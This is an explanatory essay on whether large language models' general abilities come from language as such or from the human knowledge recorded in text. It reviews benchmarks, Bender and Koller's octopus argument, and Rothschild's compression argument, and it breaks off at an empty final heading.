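# Whether language models' general abilities come from language itself or from the human culture recorded in text

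## What training on text does, and two explanations of why it works

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and its basic training consists of predicting text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A program trained to predict text can be expected to write grammatical sentences, but it is harder to explain why these models can also write software, diagnose patients from case descriptions and prove mathematical theorems. Researchers disagree about whether these wider abilities come from language itself or from the human culture recorded in text.

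### Predicting the next token

Before a model sees any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, puts the usual figure at about one to three tokens per word. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Take this unfinished sentence:

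> The number of legs on three spiders is

Suppose a language model has to predict the next word after "The number of legs on three spiders is". Grammar rules out "went" but allows "hairy". The meaning of "number" rules out "hairy" and suggests that the next word is probably a numeral. To predict the right numeral, the model needs to know that a spider has eight legs and multiply eight by three to get "twenty-four". Knowledge of grammar, word meanings, facts and arithmetic each raises the probability of the right word, and the training does not distinguish between them.

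Pretraining is the main stage of training. The model works through an enormous collection of text and, at each position, predicts the next token. A procedure compares the prediction with the token the writer used and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. Some models, such as Google's BERT, learn instead to fill in tokens hidden in the middle of a sentence. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, according to figures cited in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026).

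The usual measure of how well a model predicts is perplexity. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th of them probability p_i, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p_i ).

A model that gives every actual token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. But as the spider sentence shows, a model can lower its perplexity by learning grammar, facts, or arithmetic, and the average does not show which of these it has learned.

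Companies then train the pretrained model further. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as documents paired with good summaries. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that these examples work only if the model is already large and well trained on text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A current model that solves a hard mathematics problem has usually been trained on attempting such problems as well as on text about mathematics, so its ability cannot be attributed entirely to pretraining.

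In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from its prompt, with no training and no change to its weights. For example, if a user types "ant 6, horse 4, spider" and the model continues with "8", it has picked up the task of giving the number of legs from two examples. Those examples do not carry over to a new conversation.

### The puzzle and the proposed answers

Rothschild writes that before anyone built a large next-token predictor, one might reasonably have expected it to have some command of grammar and to stay roughly on topic. Jokes and complex reasoning shocked even people in the field. OpenAI researchers were similarly surprised that GPT-3, their 2020 model, could write simple programs from a description, though nobody had explicitly trained it to, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Lupyan et al. cite a 2024 study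 of diagnosis in which accuracy was "apparently superhuman". Later models, which were also trained with much reinforcement learning, have proved theorems that no person had proved.

Language models gain general abilities partly because those abilities help them predict text. A medical case report often ends with a diagnosis, and a model that can work out the diagnosis will predict the ending better than one that cannot. This explains why training favors such abilities, but it does not explain why training succeeds in producing them or show whether another kind of data would have worked as well.

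According to the form explanation, general abilities come mainly from linguistic competence, meaning command of a language's grammar and word meanings, or from the properties of language as a medium. On this view, language describes situations briefly and abstractly, and a system that has mastered it can draw inferences about anything it can express.

The content explanation is that general abilities come mainly from cultural content, meaning the facts, concepts, methods, arguments and worked solutions that people have accumulated and recorded in text. On this view, a model can program because programmers worked out how to program and wrote down what they learned, and language carried their work to the model.

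Rothschild defends a version of the form explanation, with the slogan "Natural language makes general inference computationally tractable." Lupyan et al. combine the two explanations, arguing that language is a compact code built by generations of people, so anyone who learns the words inherits the abstractions. They give the example of number words, which hardly anyone could invent but children learn along with the rest of their vocabulary. In the spider sentence, the eight legs are plainly content, but it is less clear how to classify the multiplication, because people invented the method and wrote it down, yet "three" and "eight" are ordinary English words.

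*Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, distinguishes formal competence, getting the language right, from functional competence, using language to get things done in the world. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between form and content. But formal and functional competence are skills that a system may have or lack, while form and content are explanations of where the skills come from.

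A popular idea related to the content explanation comes from the writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 compared a language model to a "blurry JPEG" of the web, a compressed copy that has lost the exact wording. He argued that the compression makes the output look original even though the model has no real capacity to reason. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that compression may be how a model forms the internal representations that guide its behavior. This limited point seems right, because storing every answer takes more room than storing a method that generates them, so pressure to compress favors learning the method. The content explanation therefore does not require that models merely look things up.

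General abilities may instead come from practice on sequence structure, rather than from language or culture as such. Sequence structure means statistical and computational regularities such as repetition, nesting and hidden rules, which can also occur in data without words. If this explanation is right, text may simply have been the most plentiful source of such patterns. Lupyan et al. say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on non-linguistic data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with the more distinctively human abilities, such as analogy and reasoning about other minds.

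If the form explanation is right, acquiring language may by itself have changed what early humans could think. If the content explanation is right, language mattered to them chiefly because it let each generation inherit what earlier ones had learned. Evidence from models can only suggest which is true of people, and Rothschild, who thinks models show that learning a language can unlock cognitive abilities, leaves open how far this holds for humans. The answer also matters for forecasts of AI. If models' abilities come from the written record, progress may slow once they have absorbed it, unless experiments or practice supply something new. If their abilities come from language as a medium of reasoning, the size of the record limits them less. New theorems are evidence against the idea that models can only repeat what they have read, but a defender of the content explanation can say that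 the model combined methods already on record.

### The tests that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few standard tests, called benchmarks. Interpreting a score requires knowing the chance level, which is the score that blind guessing would earn. The scores below date from when researchers introduced the tests, so they are a poor guide to the largest models of 2026. The tests remain useful for small models, which most of the controlled experiments use.

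*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other, almost identical, is not, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%, and the model needs no special training to take the test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) instead compares the probability per token. Individual people agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2, the strongest model then tested, scored 81.5%. A program that only counts runs of up to five words scored 61.2%, so a score above chance doesn't necessarily show knowledge of grammar. Templates produce the sentences, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*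 (2023) criticizes the results as structurally monotonous and often implausible. Implausibility does limited harm, since both sentences in a pair are equally odd. The monotony is more serious, because it narrows the range of grammar that the test covers.

Many words in BLiMP seldom occur in speech to children, which makes the test unfair to a model trained on such speech. *BabyBERTa* (Huebner, Sulem and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced Zorro, a similar test with a smaller and more familiar vocabulary. A typical pair is "where does the bird go?" and "where does the birds go?", and chance is again 50%. The sentences are often deliberate nonsense, so that a model cannot succeed by knowing which words usually go together. Zorro is easier than BLiMP because it leaves out the types of pair on which earlier models had done badly. The version on the project's page, *Zorro*, differs from the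 one in the original experiments, so scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable.

EWoK moves from grammar to basic knowledge of the world. In an item from Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, a piano stands in front of Ali, and Ali turns either left or right. The model has to find "The piano is right of Ali" more probable after the left turn than after the right turn, and the reverse for "The piano is left of Ali". To score a target sentence T after a context C, one adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

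log P(T | C) = Σ log P(t_k | C, t_<k),

where t_<k stands for the tokens of T that come before t_k. Both matches earn a full point and one match earns half, so a model that ignores the context gets 50%. The design is clever because each target is correct in one context and wrong in the other, and a model gains nothing from having seen one of them more often in its training text. People scored 95% and the best of twenty openly available models 80%. Spatial relations were the hardest domain for the models, with an average of 62%, and social interactions the easiest, with 86%.

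*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tests whether a language model can apply what it knows about a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one. It first checks that the model finds "can fly" more probable after "A robin" than after "A penguin". It then introduces a made-up animal and tests whether the model infers that if a wug is a robin, a wug can fly. This is called property inheritance, and no model can have read the answer, because wugs do not exist. Chance is 50% on each comparison. The 22 models in the study often passed this version, but performance collapsed when another sentence was added saying that a dax is a penguin, and some of the larger models fell below chance. At least in 2022, the models had the fact about robins but could not reliably use it.

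*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) collects nine older tasks in language understanding. In several, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from the accompanying diagnostic set, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. Most of the tasks have two or three possible answers, and some are scored by measures other than accuracy, so the collection has no single chance level. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), people given brief instructions averaged 87.1, and the best systems rose from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year. Researchers normally fine-tune a model on each task first, so a GLUE score reflects what the model learned from the task's examples as well as from pretraining.

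ARC consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions written for pupils of about 8 to 13. One asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking, and offers luster, mass, weight and hardness. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put a question in the harder Challenge Set only if two simple programs both got it wrong. One program searched the web for a sentence stating the answer, and the other picked the option whose words most often occur near the words of the question. The second program failed on the mineral question because "mineral" often appears near "hardness". Yet a sampled analysis suggested that a collection of 14 million science sentences touched on knowledge relevant to 95% of the Challenge questions, though a model still had to put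 that knowledge together.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems, each taking two to eight steps. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among sixteen people, so there are 96 cookies and each person gets 6. The model must produce the number itself, so a guess is almost never right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model to write out its steps, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained it to give the answer straight away, it solved 5.2%. Both explanations fit this result, since writing out the steps is a way of reasoning in language and also imitates solutions that people wrote. GSM8K and the ARC Challenge Set were still in use in 2026, for example in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

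HumanEval, finally, tests programming with 164 problems. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because solutions to existing problems were already all over GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied their training data. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers standing in even positions of a list (counting from zero), so that 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. A program passes if it gives the right output on every one of a set of automatic checks. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, one generates n programs for a problem, counts the number c that pass, and computes

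pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain no working program. With four programs of which one works, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 50%. The measure rises quickly with k. If 50 of 200 programs work, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is already above 90%, in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A high pass@100 may thus mean only that a model gets there occasionally.

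GPT-3 solved none of the problems on this test. Codex, a GPT model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python code, solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. They had expected the earlier training on ordinary language to help. It made learning faster, but they saw no improvement in the final results over models trained on code from scratch, possibly because there was so much code. This favors the content explanation, at least for programming, though Python files are full of English comments, so the models trained from scratch were also trained on some English.

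## What counts as linguistic form, cultural content and general ability

Whether a model's abilities come from language depends partly on which of the things it learns from text one counts as language.

### Five things a model can learn from text

Sequence structure doesn't require words. The usual example is brackets, which close in the right order in `([]){}`, while two pairs cross in `([)]{}`. Grammar is specific to a language, as when English requires "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". Word meaning is what a word contributes to sentences, including the inferences that anyone who knows the word accepts, such as from "Kim killed the spider" to "the spider died". Facts go beyond word meaning, since someone can understand the word "spider" and still wrongly think that spiders have six legs. Methods are ways of solving problems, such as long multiplication or diagnosing an illness by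 ruling out the alternatives.

Grammar and word meaning belong to linguistic competence, facts and methods to cultural content, and sequence structure to neither.

Models do not learn all of these at the same time. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) tested ten versions of OLMo-2, an openly released model, saved at different points in its training. The tests covered brackets, English grammar, arithmetic and school science. Grammar scores improved abruptly at one stage, while the other scores changed at different times.

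Models also draw on their training text differently for facts than for methods. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced models' answers to the training documents that had most influenced them. Factual answers depended heavily on particular documents. Answers to mathematical reasoning problems depended less on any single document, and a document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type, apparently because it showed how to carry out the procedure.

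Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, compared 23 models with between 135 million and 32 billion weights. Scores for factual recall rose about twice as steeply with size as scores for vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning. Part of this gap may come from the tests, since guessing earns about half marks on most of the language tests and almost nothing on trivia questions, leaving the language scores less room to rise. Collado-Montañez and colleagues also concede that the boundary between language and knowledge is hard to draw, because people rely on shared knowledge whenever they communicate.

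### Three senses of "form"

Writers on language models use "form" for the observable marks of a language, for competence in its grammar and meanings, and for language as a compact medium. The best-known argument about form concerns the marks. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realization of language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning, for them, is a relation

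M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an utterance is to recover i from e. Intents concern things outside language, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, without ever seeing the islands. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea,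 great job!" because B often said that. But it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help, the octopus cannot give useful advice. In a stricter version of the argument, a model reads all the Java programs on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run one.

The bear example is the weakest part of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. The octopus has overheard only two islanders chatting, whereas a web-trained model's data includes survival manuals, so the octopus may fail for lack of content rather than meaning. Bender and Koller also reported that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could. But Mahowald and colleagues note that GPT-3, which learned by the same kind of text prediction, did well at adding two-digit numbers. The argument may still be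 right about meaning, but it does not reliably show what text-trained models can't do in text.

That matters for the form explanation because linguistic competence includes word meaning. If marks alone cannot teach word meanings, models' abilities cannot rest on having mastered them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. For example, a postage stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered, whether it is made of paper or glass. Text records such relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. People born blind also learn about appearance through language. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), what they learn this way about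 how animals look agrees with sighted people's knowledge on most dimensions but diverges on color.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen offer another reply. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because belonging to a community that uses the name is enough, and models may gain the ability to refer to things in the same way. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

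Jin and Rinard (2023) ran an experiment close to the Java case in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by five examples of starting and finishing grids. Small classifiers could partly recover the robot's position at intermediate steps from the model's internal activity, although the training text never showed those positions. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs 92.4% of the time. Bender and Koller count examples of inputs and outputs as partial grounding, so this result does not refute them. But they acknowledge that the code on GitHub contains such examples, so their pure case, which has none, is rather remote from real models.

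Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give the skeptical argument a narrower and more exact form. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty about M that remains after reading U is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U),

the ambiguity that would remain even in context plus the part that only context can resolve. If there are K possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

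p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(K − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. Suppose someone shouts "Water!" and four intentions are equally likely. Then H(M | U) is 2 bits and p is 25%, the same as for guessing, however much text the listener has read. This limit concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion. A model could still know what "water" means, and the rest of a document often supplies some of the missing context.

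Even if Bender and Koller are entirely right, their argument would not show that content explains models' abilities, because a model receives both a grammar book and a chemistry textbook as marks. The claim that form explains these abilities has to use "form" in one of the other senses, either competence in grammar and meaning or Rothschild's idea of language as a medium compact enough to make reasoning manageable.

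### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues use "formal competence" to mean nearly the same thing as linguistic competence. It covers knowing which words are possible, how they combine and what they mean in a sentence. They use "functional competence" for formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and reasoning about other people. For example, knowing what "pumpkin" contributes to a sentence is part of formal competence, while general knowledge about pumpkins is part of functional competence.

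The distinction is based on evidence from the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, go on speaking but may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange.

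Language models also separate formal from functional abilities, but only partly. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 passed 80% on the BLiMP grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training. It needed at least 300 billion to consistently beat chance on false-belief tasks, which typically ask where a person will look for an object that someone moved in their absence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) searched five models for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can do a task on their own. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language network. Formal circuits did, however, perform better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

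Lupyan et al. object that an ability is not shown to be independent of language just because it uses separate mechanisms. Someone who learned chess from a book can still play after losing the book. Similarly, language may help to build an ability that later works without it. They point out that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with tests of understanding what other people believe, while adults who lose language show no pronounced difficulty with them. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) had already argued that abilities that use separate mechanisms did not necessarily develop separately.

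The objection seems right, and Mahowald and colleagues accept much of it, since they allow that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. But the objection does not favor the form explanation over the content explanation, because a child without language misses grammar and vocabulary as well as everything other people would have said about their thoughts.

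### Borderline cases

Translation gives a rough test of content, which should stay the same when the language changes. A recipe translated from English into Japanese has different words and grammar, but a cook who follows it gets the same dish. The recipe's content includes the fact that the sauce has to simmer for twenty minutes, but knowing what "simmer" means is part of linguistic competence.

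A proof also remains valid when translated, even into notation that a computer can check, so its overall strategy is a method. Its individual steps are harder to classify. Anyone who understands "all" can infer "seven is odd" from "all primes above two are odd" and "seven is a prime above two". Collado-Montañez and colleagues count recognizing that one sentence follows from another as semantic competence. Semantic competence may therefore be enough to follow each step of a proof, though someone first had to discover which steps to take.

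Number words are both vocabulary and cultural inventions, so they belong to both linguistic competence and cultural content. Lupyan et al. report that people without number words struggle with exact quantities even when they live in a numerate society. A workable rule is to count as competence whatever a learner needs to understand ordinary sentences. By that rule, knowing that "twenty-four" names the number after twenty-three is competence, while knowing how to multiply three by eight is content.

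Falsifying every fact in a text would also change its language, because readers learn what words mean partly from what the text says about the things they name. An encyclopedia in perfect English in which every article is false could still teach grammar as well as a true one. It could also teach sound methods, such as addition, if it added up its invented populations correctly. A reader could even learn the word "city" from an article that puts Paris in Peru. But if the encyclopedia stated that spiders have wheels and run on diesel, the reader would reasonably conclude that a spider is a vehicle.

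A large grammatical corpus about only one village has a different defect. Its facts would be true but narrow, though it could teach nearly all of English grammar and most everyday vocabulary. It would also contain methods, because villagers divide harvests, settle debts and work out who took a missing bicycle. If a model trained on this corpus could solve chemistry problems once someone had explained the terms in everyday words, that would be strong evidence for the form explanation.

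### General ability

General ability means solving new problems across many unrelated subjects, not just recalling training text. A chess program lacks this breadth, and a system that has memorized a million quiz answers fails on new problems. Rothschild similarly requires a system to regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the domains people reason about, though not necessarily as well as people do.

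Problems can be new to different degrees. A multiplication with unfamiliar numbers is new, but a model can solve it with a method learned from text. Solving it rules out simple copying but is consistent with both explanations. A problem that no recorded methods solve, even in combination, is new in a stronger sense, and success on it is harder to explain by the cultural content of the text.

### The question as an experiment

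The two explanations differ on what causes a model's general ability. Comparing them requires knowing how much general ability a model would have if its training data had taught it only a language, or only what people know. The ideal experiment would train four copies of the same network with equal amounts of data and computation, changing only what the data contained.

| Training data | Prediction of the form explanation | Prediction of the content explanation |
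|---|---|---|
| Neither: sequences without words or human knowledge | Little general ability | Little general ability |
| Competence only: text that teaches a whole language but no facts or methods | Most of an ordinary model's ability | Fluent sentences and little more |
| Content only: facts and methods in something other than a natural language | Narrow skills at best | Most of an ordinary model's ability |
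| Both: ordinary text | High general ability | High general ability |

The four models would not share a language, so each would need the same brief training in how to read the test questions. The questions would also have to state any facts they depended on, or the model with competence only would fail because it lacked those facts.

Ordinary pretraining supplies both competence and content, so ChatGPT's success doesn't show which of them its general abilities come from. For the form explanation, the table gives only the predictions of the competence version. The version based on language as a medium allows that competence alone may not be enough, since a reasoner needs something to reason about. It predicts that the same content will produce much more ability when it comes in a natural language, so comparing "both" with "content only" tests it. If general ability comes from practice on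 sequence structure, a model trained on neither could do surprisingly well, provided its data had rich enough patterns. Ability might also appear only when competence and content are both present, in which case it would make little sense to divide the credit between them.

Researchers can build the "neither" and "both" conditions, but they can only approximate the other two. One way to approximate the "competence only" condition is to stop a model from memorizing facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), software marks facts about particular people, places and things in the training text and copies them to a database. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting those facts, so it learns to look them up instead. A later system of this kind, *Co-LMLM* (2026), kept its performance on language-understanding tasks. Memorizing such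 facts is evidently not essential to those tasks, but the training text still contained methods, arguments and common sense.

Another approximation is to train on less text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. With 100 million words, RoBERTa came within 9 points of people on BLiMP, and the rest of the text added only 6 points. On most of the tasks tested from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, scores rose fastest beyond a billion words. Most of these later gains must come from something besides grammar. Facts and common sense are the obvious candidates, though more text also brings rarer words and more practice of every kind.

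The content-only condition is the hardest to approximate. Computer code and formal proofs contain worked solutions with few English sentences, but programmers use English names and comments, and programming languages have their own grammars and vocabularies. Wordless videos can show how to tie a knot or knead dough, but they can hardly convey why there are infinitely many primes.

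## The argument that language itself makes general reasoning possible

Nobody has trained the four matched models that would separate language from content, so Rothschild argues from the systems that companies and universities have already built. His argument has three premises:

1. AI systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many domains.
2. AI systems without such training do not.
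3. The best explanation of the difference is that natural language compresses and abstracts information enough to make general reasoning tractable, meaning feasible with the data and computing power available.

Rothschild finished the draft in September 2024. In a May 2026 note, he acknowledges that later systems would need discussion but doubts that they would change the basic argument.

### Whether language models reason across domains

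General reasoning can combine several domains in one inference, where a domain is a subject matter such as number, location or the goals of other agents. Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move toward the lower side and might fall off, depending on the slope and friction. The answer draws on knowledge of tables, toilet rolls and physics, but it omits that a roll standing on its end would probably stay put.

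One objection is that a language model works in only one domain, language. Rothschild replies by imagining a fluent idiot, a system that has mastered English but cannot reason. When asked why different US states have different birds as mascots, it answers that birds build nests in many states. A model that gives sensible answers must therefore be doing more than producing English. The reply works, but it also shows that linguistic competence does not guarantee general ability. Rothschild therefore has to rely on the other version of the form explanation, in which language matters as a medium.

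The first premise is stronger now than it was in 2024, when Rothschild listed logic, mathematics and long arguments as weak points of language models. Since then, models trained partly with reinforcement learning have proved new theorems.

### Why compression would make prediction easier

Tolstoy's *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes as text, as much as about 36 seconds of video at the quality of a very poor video call. Rothschild also compares two ways of telling someone about a theft. The words "your bicycle has been stolen" take roughly 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows what the thief looked like and how the thief broke the lock, but someone who wants to convey only that the bicycle is gone cannot easily leave those details out.

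Such details also make prediction harder. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 options for the next token, while a picture of just 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions. As Rothschild notes, the number of options matters less than how predictable they are, and nearly all of those pictures are noise that no camera would record. Still, much uncertainty remains even among the realistic pictures.

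Suppose a video shows a man standing next to a locked bicycle. Let X be the next few seconds of the video, and let Z be whether he cuts the lock or walks on. Anyone who watches X can tell which happened, so

H(X) = H(Z) + H(X | Z),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If the two outcomes are equally likely, H(Z) is 1 bit. The other term covers everything else in the picture, such as leaves, shadows and passing cars, and might come to 10,000 bits. A model that learned to predict thieves perfectly would remove only one bit in 10,001 from its prediction error, so training would hardly reward it for doing so. Now suppose the model is reading a story that has reached the words "The man took out his bolt cutters and". What he does next might account for one bit in ten, with the rest due to the choice of wording, because the writer has already left out the leaves. These numbers are invented, but they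 show why the same training procedure could teach a model more about thieves from text than from video.

According to Rothschild, a system that learns from images has to work out which categories matter and then reason with them, while in text much of the work of choosing categories is already done. He argues that language is unusual in being both compact and able to describe nearly everything people care about. Compactness alone isn't enough, since chess notation is compact but describes only chess. He also doesn't credit the power of language to express almost anything, because a large neural network can already represent almost any relation between inputs and outputs.

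Some experimental evidence supports the claim that visual data is less efficient. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on text and images and estimated how much data of each kind makes the best use of a computing budget C. The ideal amount of text grew in proportion to C^0.53 and the ideal amount of visual data in proportion to C^0.63. These exponents imply that the ideal ratio of visual data to text rises 51-fold as a model grows from a billion to a trillion weights. A design in which each token uses only part of the network halved the gap between the exponents. The results come from predicting text and generating images, so they are evidence of how hard the two media are to learn, and only indirect evidence about reasoning. Tong and colleagues consider the compression a drawback, and call text "a lossy compression of reality" that misses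 physics and geometry.

### Video models as a test

In 2024 Rothschild wrote that no neural network had learned intuitive physics, causal reasoning and the behavior of agents from videos alone. He said he would be proved wrong by a video model with no language training whose continuations of videos showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers, or by a program that learned new games as quickly as people do.

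The cleanest test so far involves V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns from video alone. Part of each training video is hidden, and V-JEPA predicts an abstract internal representation of the missing part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos in which one was physically impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. V-JEPA passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50% and the task needed no verbal instructions.

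V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of videos, and 66% and 62% on two others. A model that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, which take in video as well as text. The language models took a somewhat different test, however, because they had to answer a question about the videos. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video beat chance. But V-JEPA showed no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

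This result supports Rothschild's view that leaving out irrelevant detail makes prediction tractable. But it shows that the abstraction need not come from language, since V-JEPA learned to abstract without it. The result doesn't refute his second premise, because telling possible from impossible events requires much less than general reasoning.

Video generators can do some tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction for each task. They tried 62 kinds of task, from detecting edges to using tools, and measured its performance more carefully on seven of them. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was announced about half a year earlier. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies that involved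 changing an object's color or size, but it did worse than chance when the object had to be rotated or reflected.

*Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025) tested six video generators on 75 small puzzles. OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 68% of them, including 11 of the 15 chess problems, which all required checkmate in one move. The other five models solved none of the chess problems. The puzzles were easy by human standards. The mazes were 3 by 3, and each Sudoku grid had nine squares with one number missing.

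None of this refutes Rothschild, because these video generators had learned from language too. Deng describes the training data of video models as "contaminated with language", and a system that turns written instructions into video must have learned how words relate to pictures. Veo 3 also came with a language model that rewrote the instructions, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, which suggests that the video generator contributed something of its own. But this result does not show what the generator would have learned without text.

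By late 2026 video generators could learn from examples in the prompt as well. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, gave Gemini Omni 1.1 a picture and a written rule for scrambling its colors. With the rule alone, the result was usually no closer to the target than the original picture was. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts they tried. An example that showed only the finished picture helped nearly as much as one that also showed the original, so the model may mostly have learned what the result should look like. On a set of 50 visual reasoning tasks, examples reduced the error only slightly. Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on video would have this ability.

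That model would be the real test, but nobody seems to have built one on the scale of Veo or Sora. Companies have little reason to, since customers want to describe the video they need. Much of the research also uses language. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) uses video without captions, but starts with a pretrained language model. Tong and colleagues normally used an image encoder trained on images paired with text. Experiments on games, DNA and synthetic sequences avoid natural language, but each covers a narrow domain. The second premise therefore still holds, though partly because few people have seriously tried to refute it.

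Some kinds of reasoning work better in a medium other than language. Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, compared a pretrained language model with a pretrained video model on grid puzzles, visual games and route planning. Each received the tasks in its own medium, and the video model needed fewer training examples. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a model that plans in sequences of images and outperforms text-based planning on spatial tasks. Rothschild can accept these results because he claims that language makes *general* reasoning tractable, which is consistent with the idea that a map may be better than a paragraph for finding a route.

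### Whether the medium or the content explains the difference

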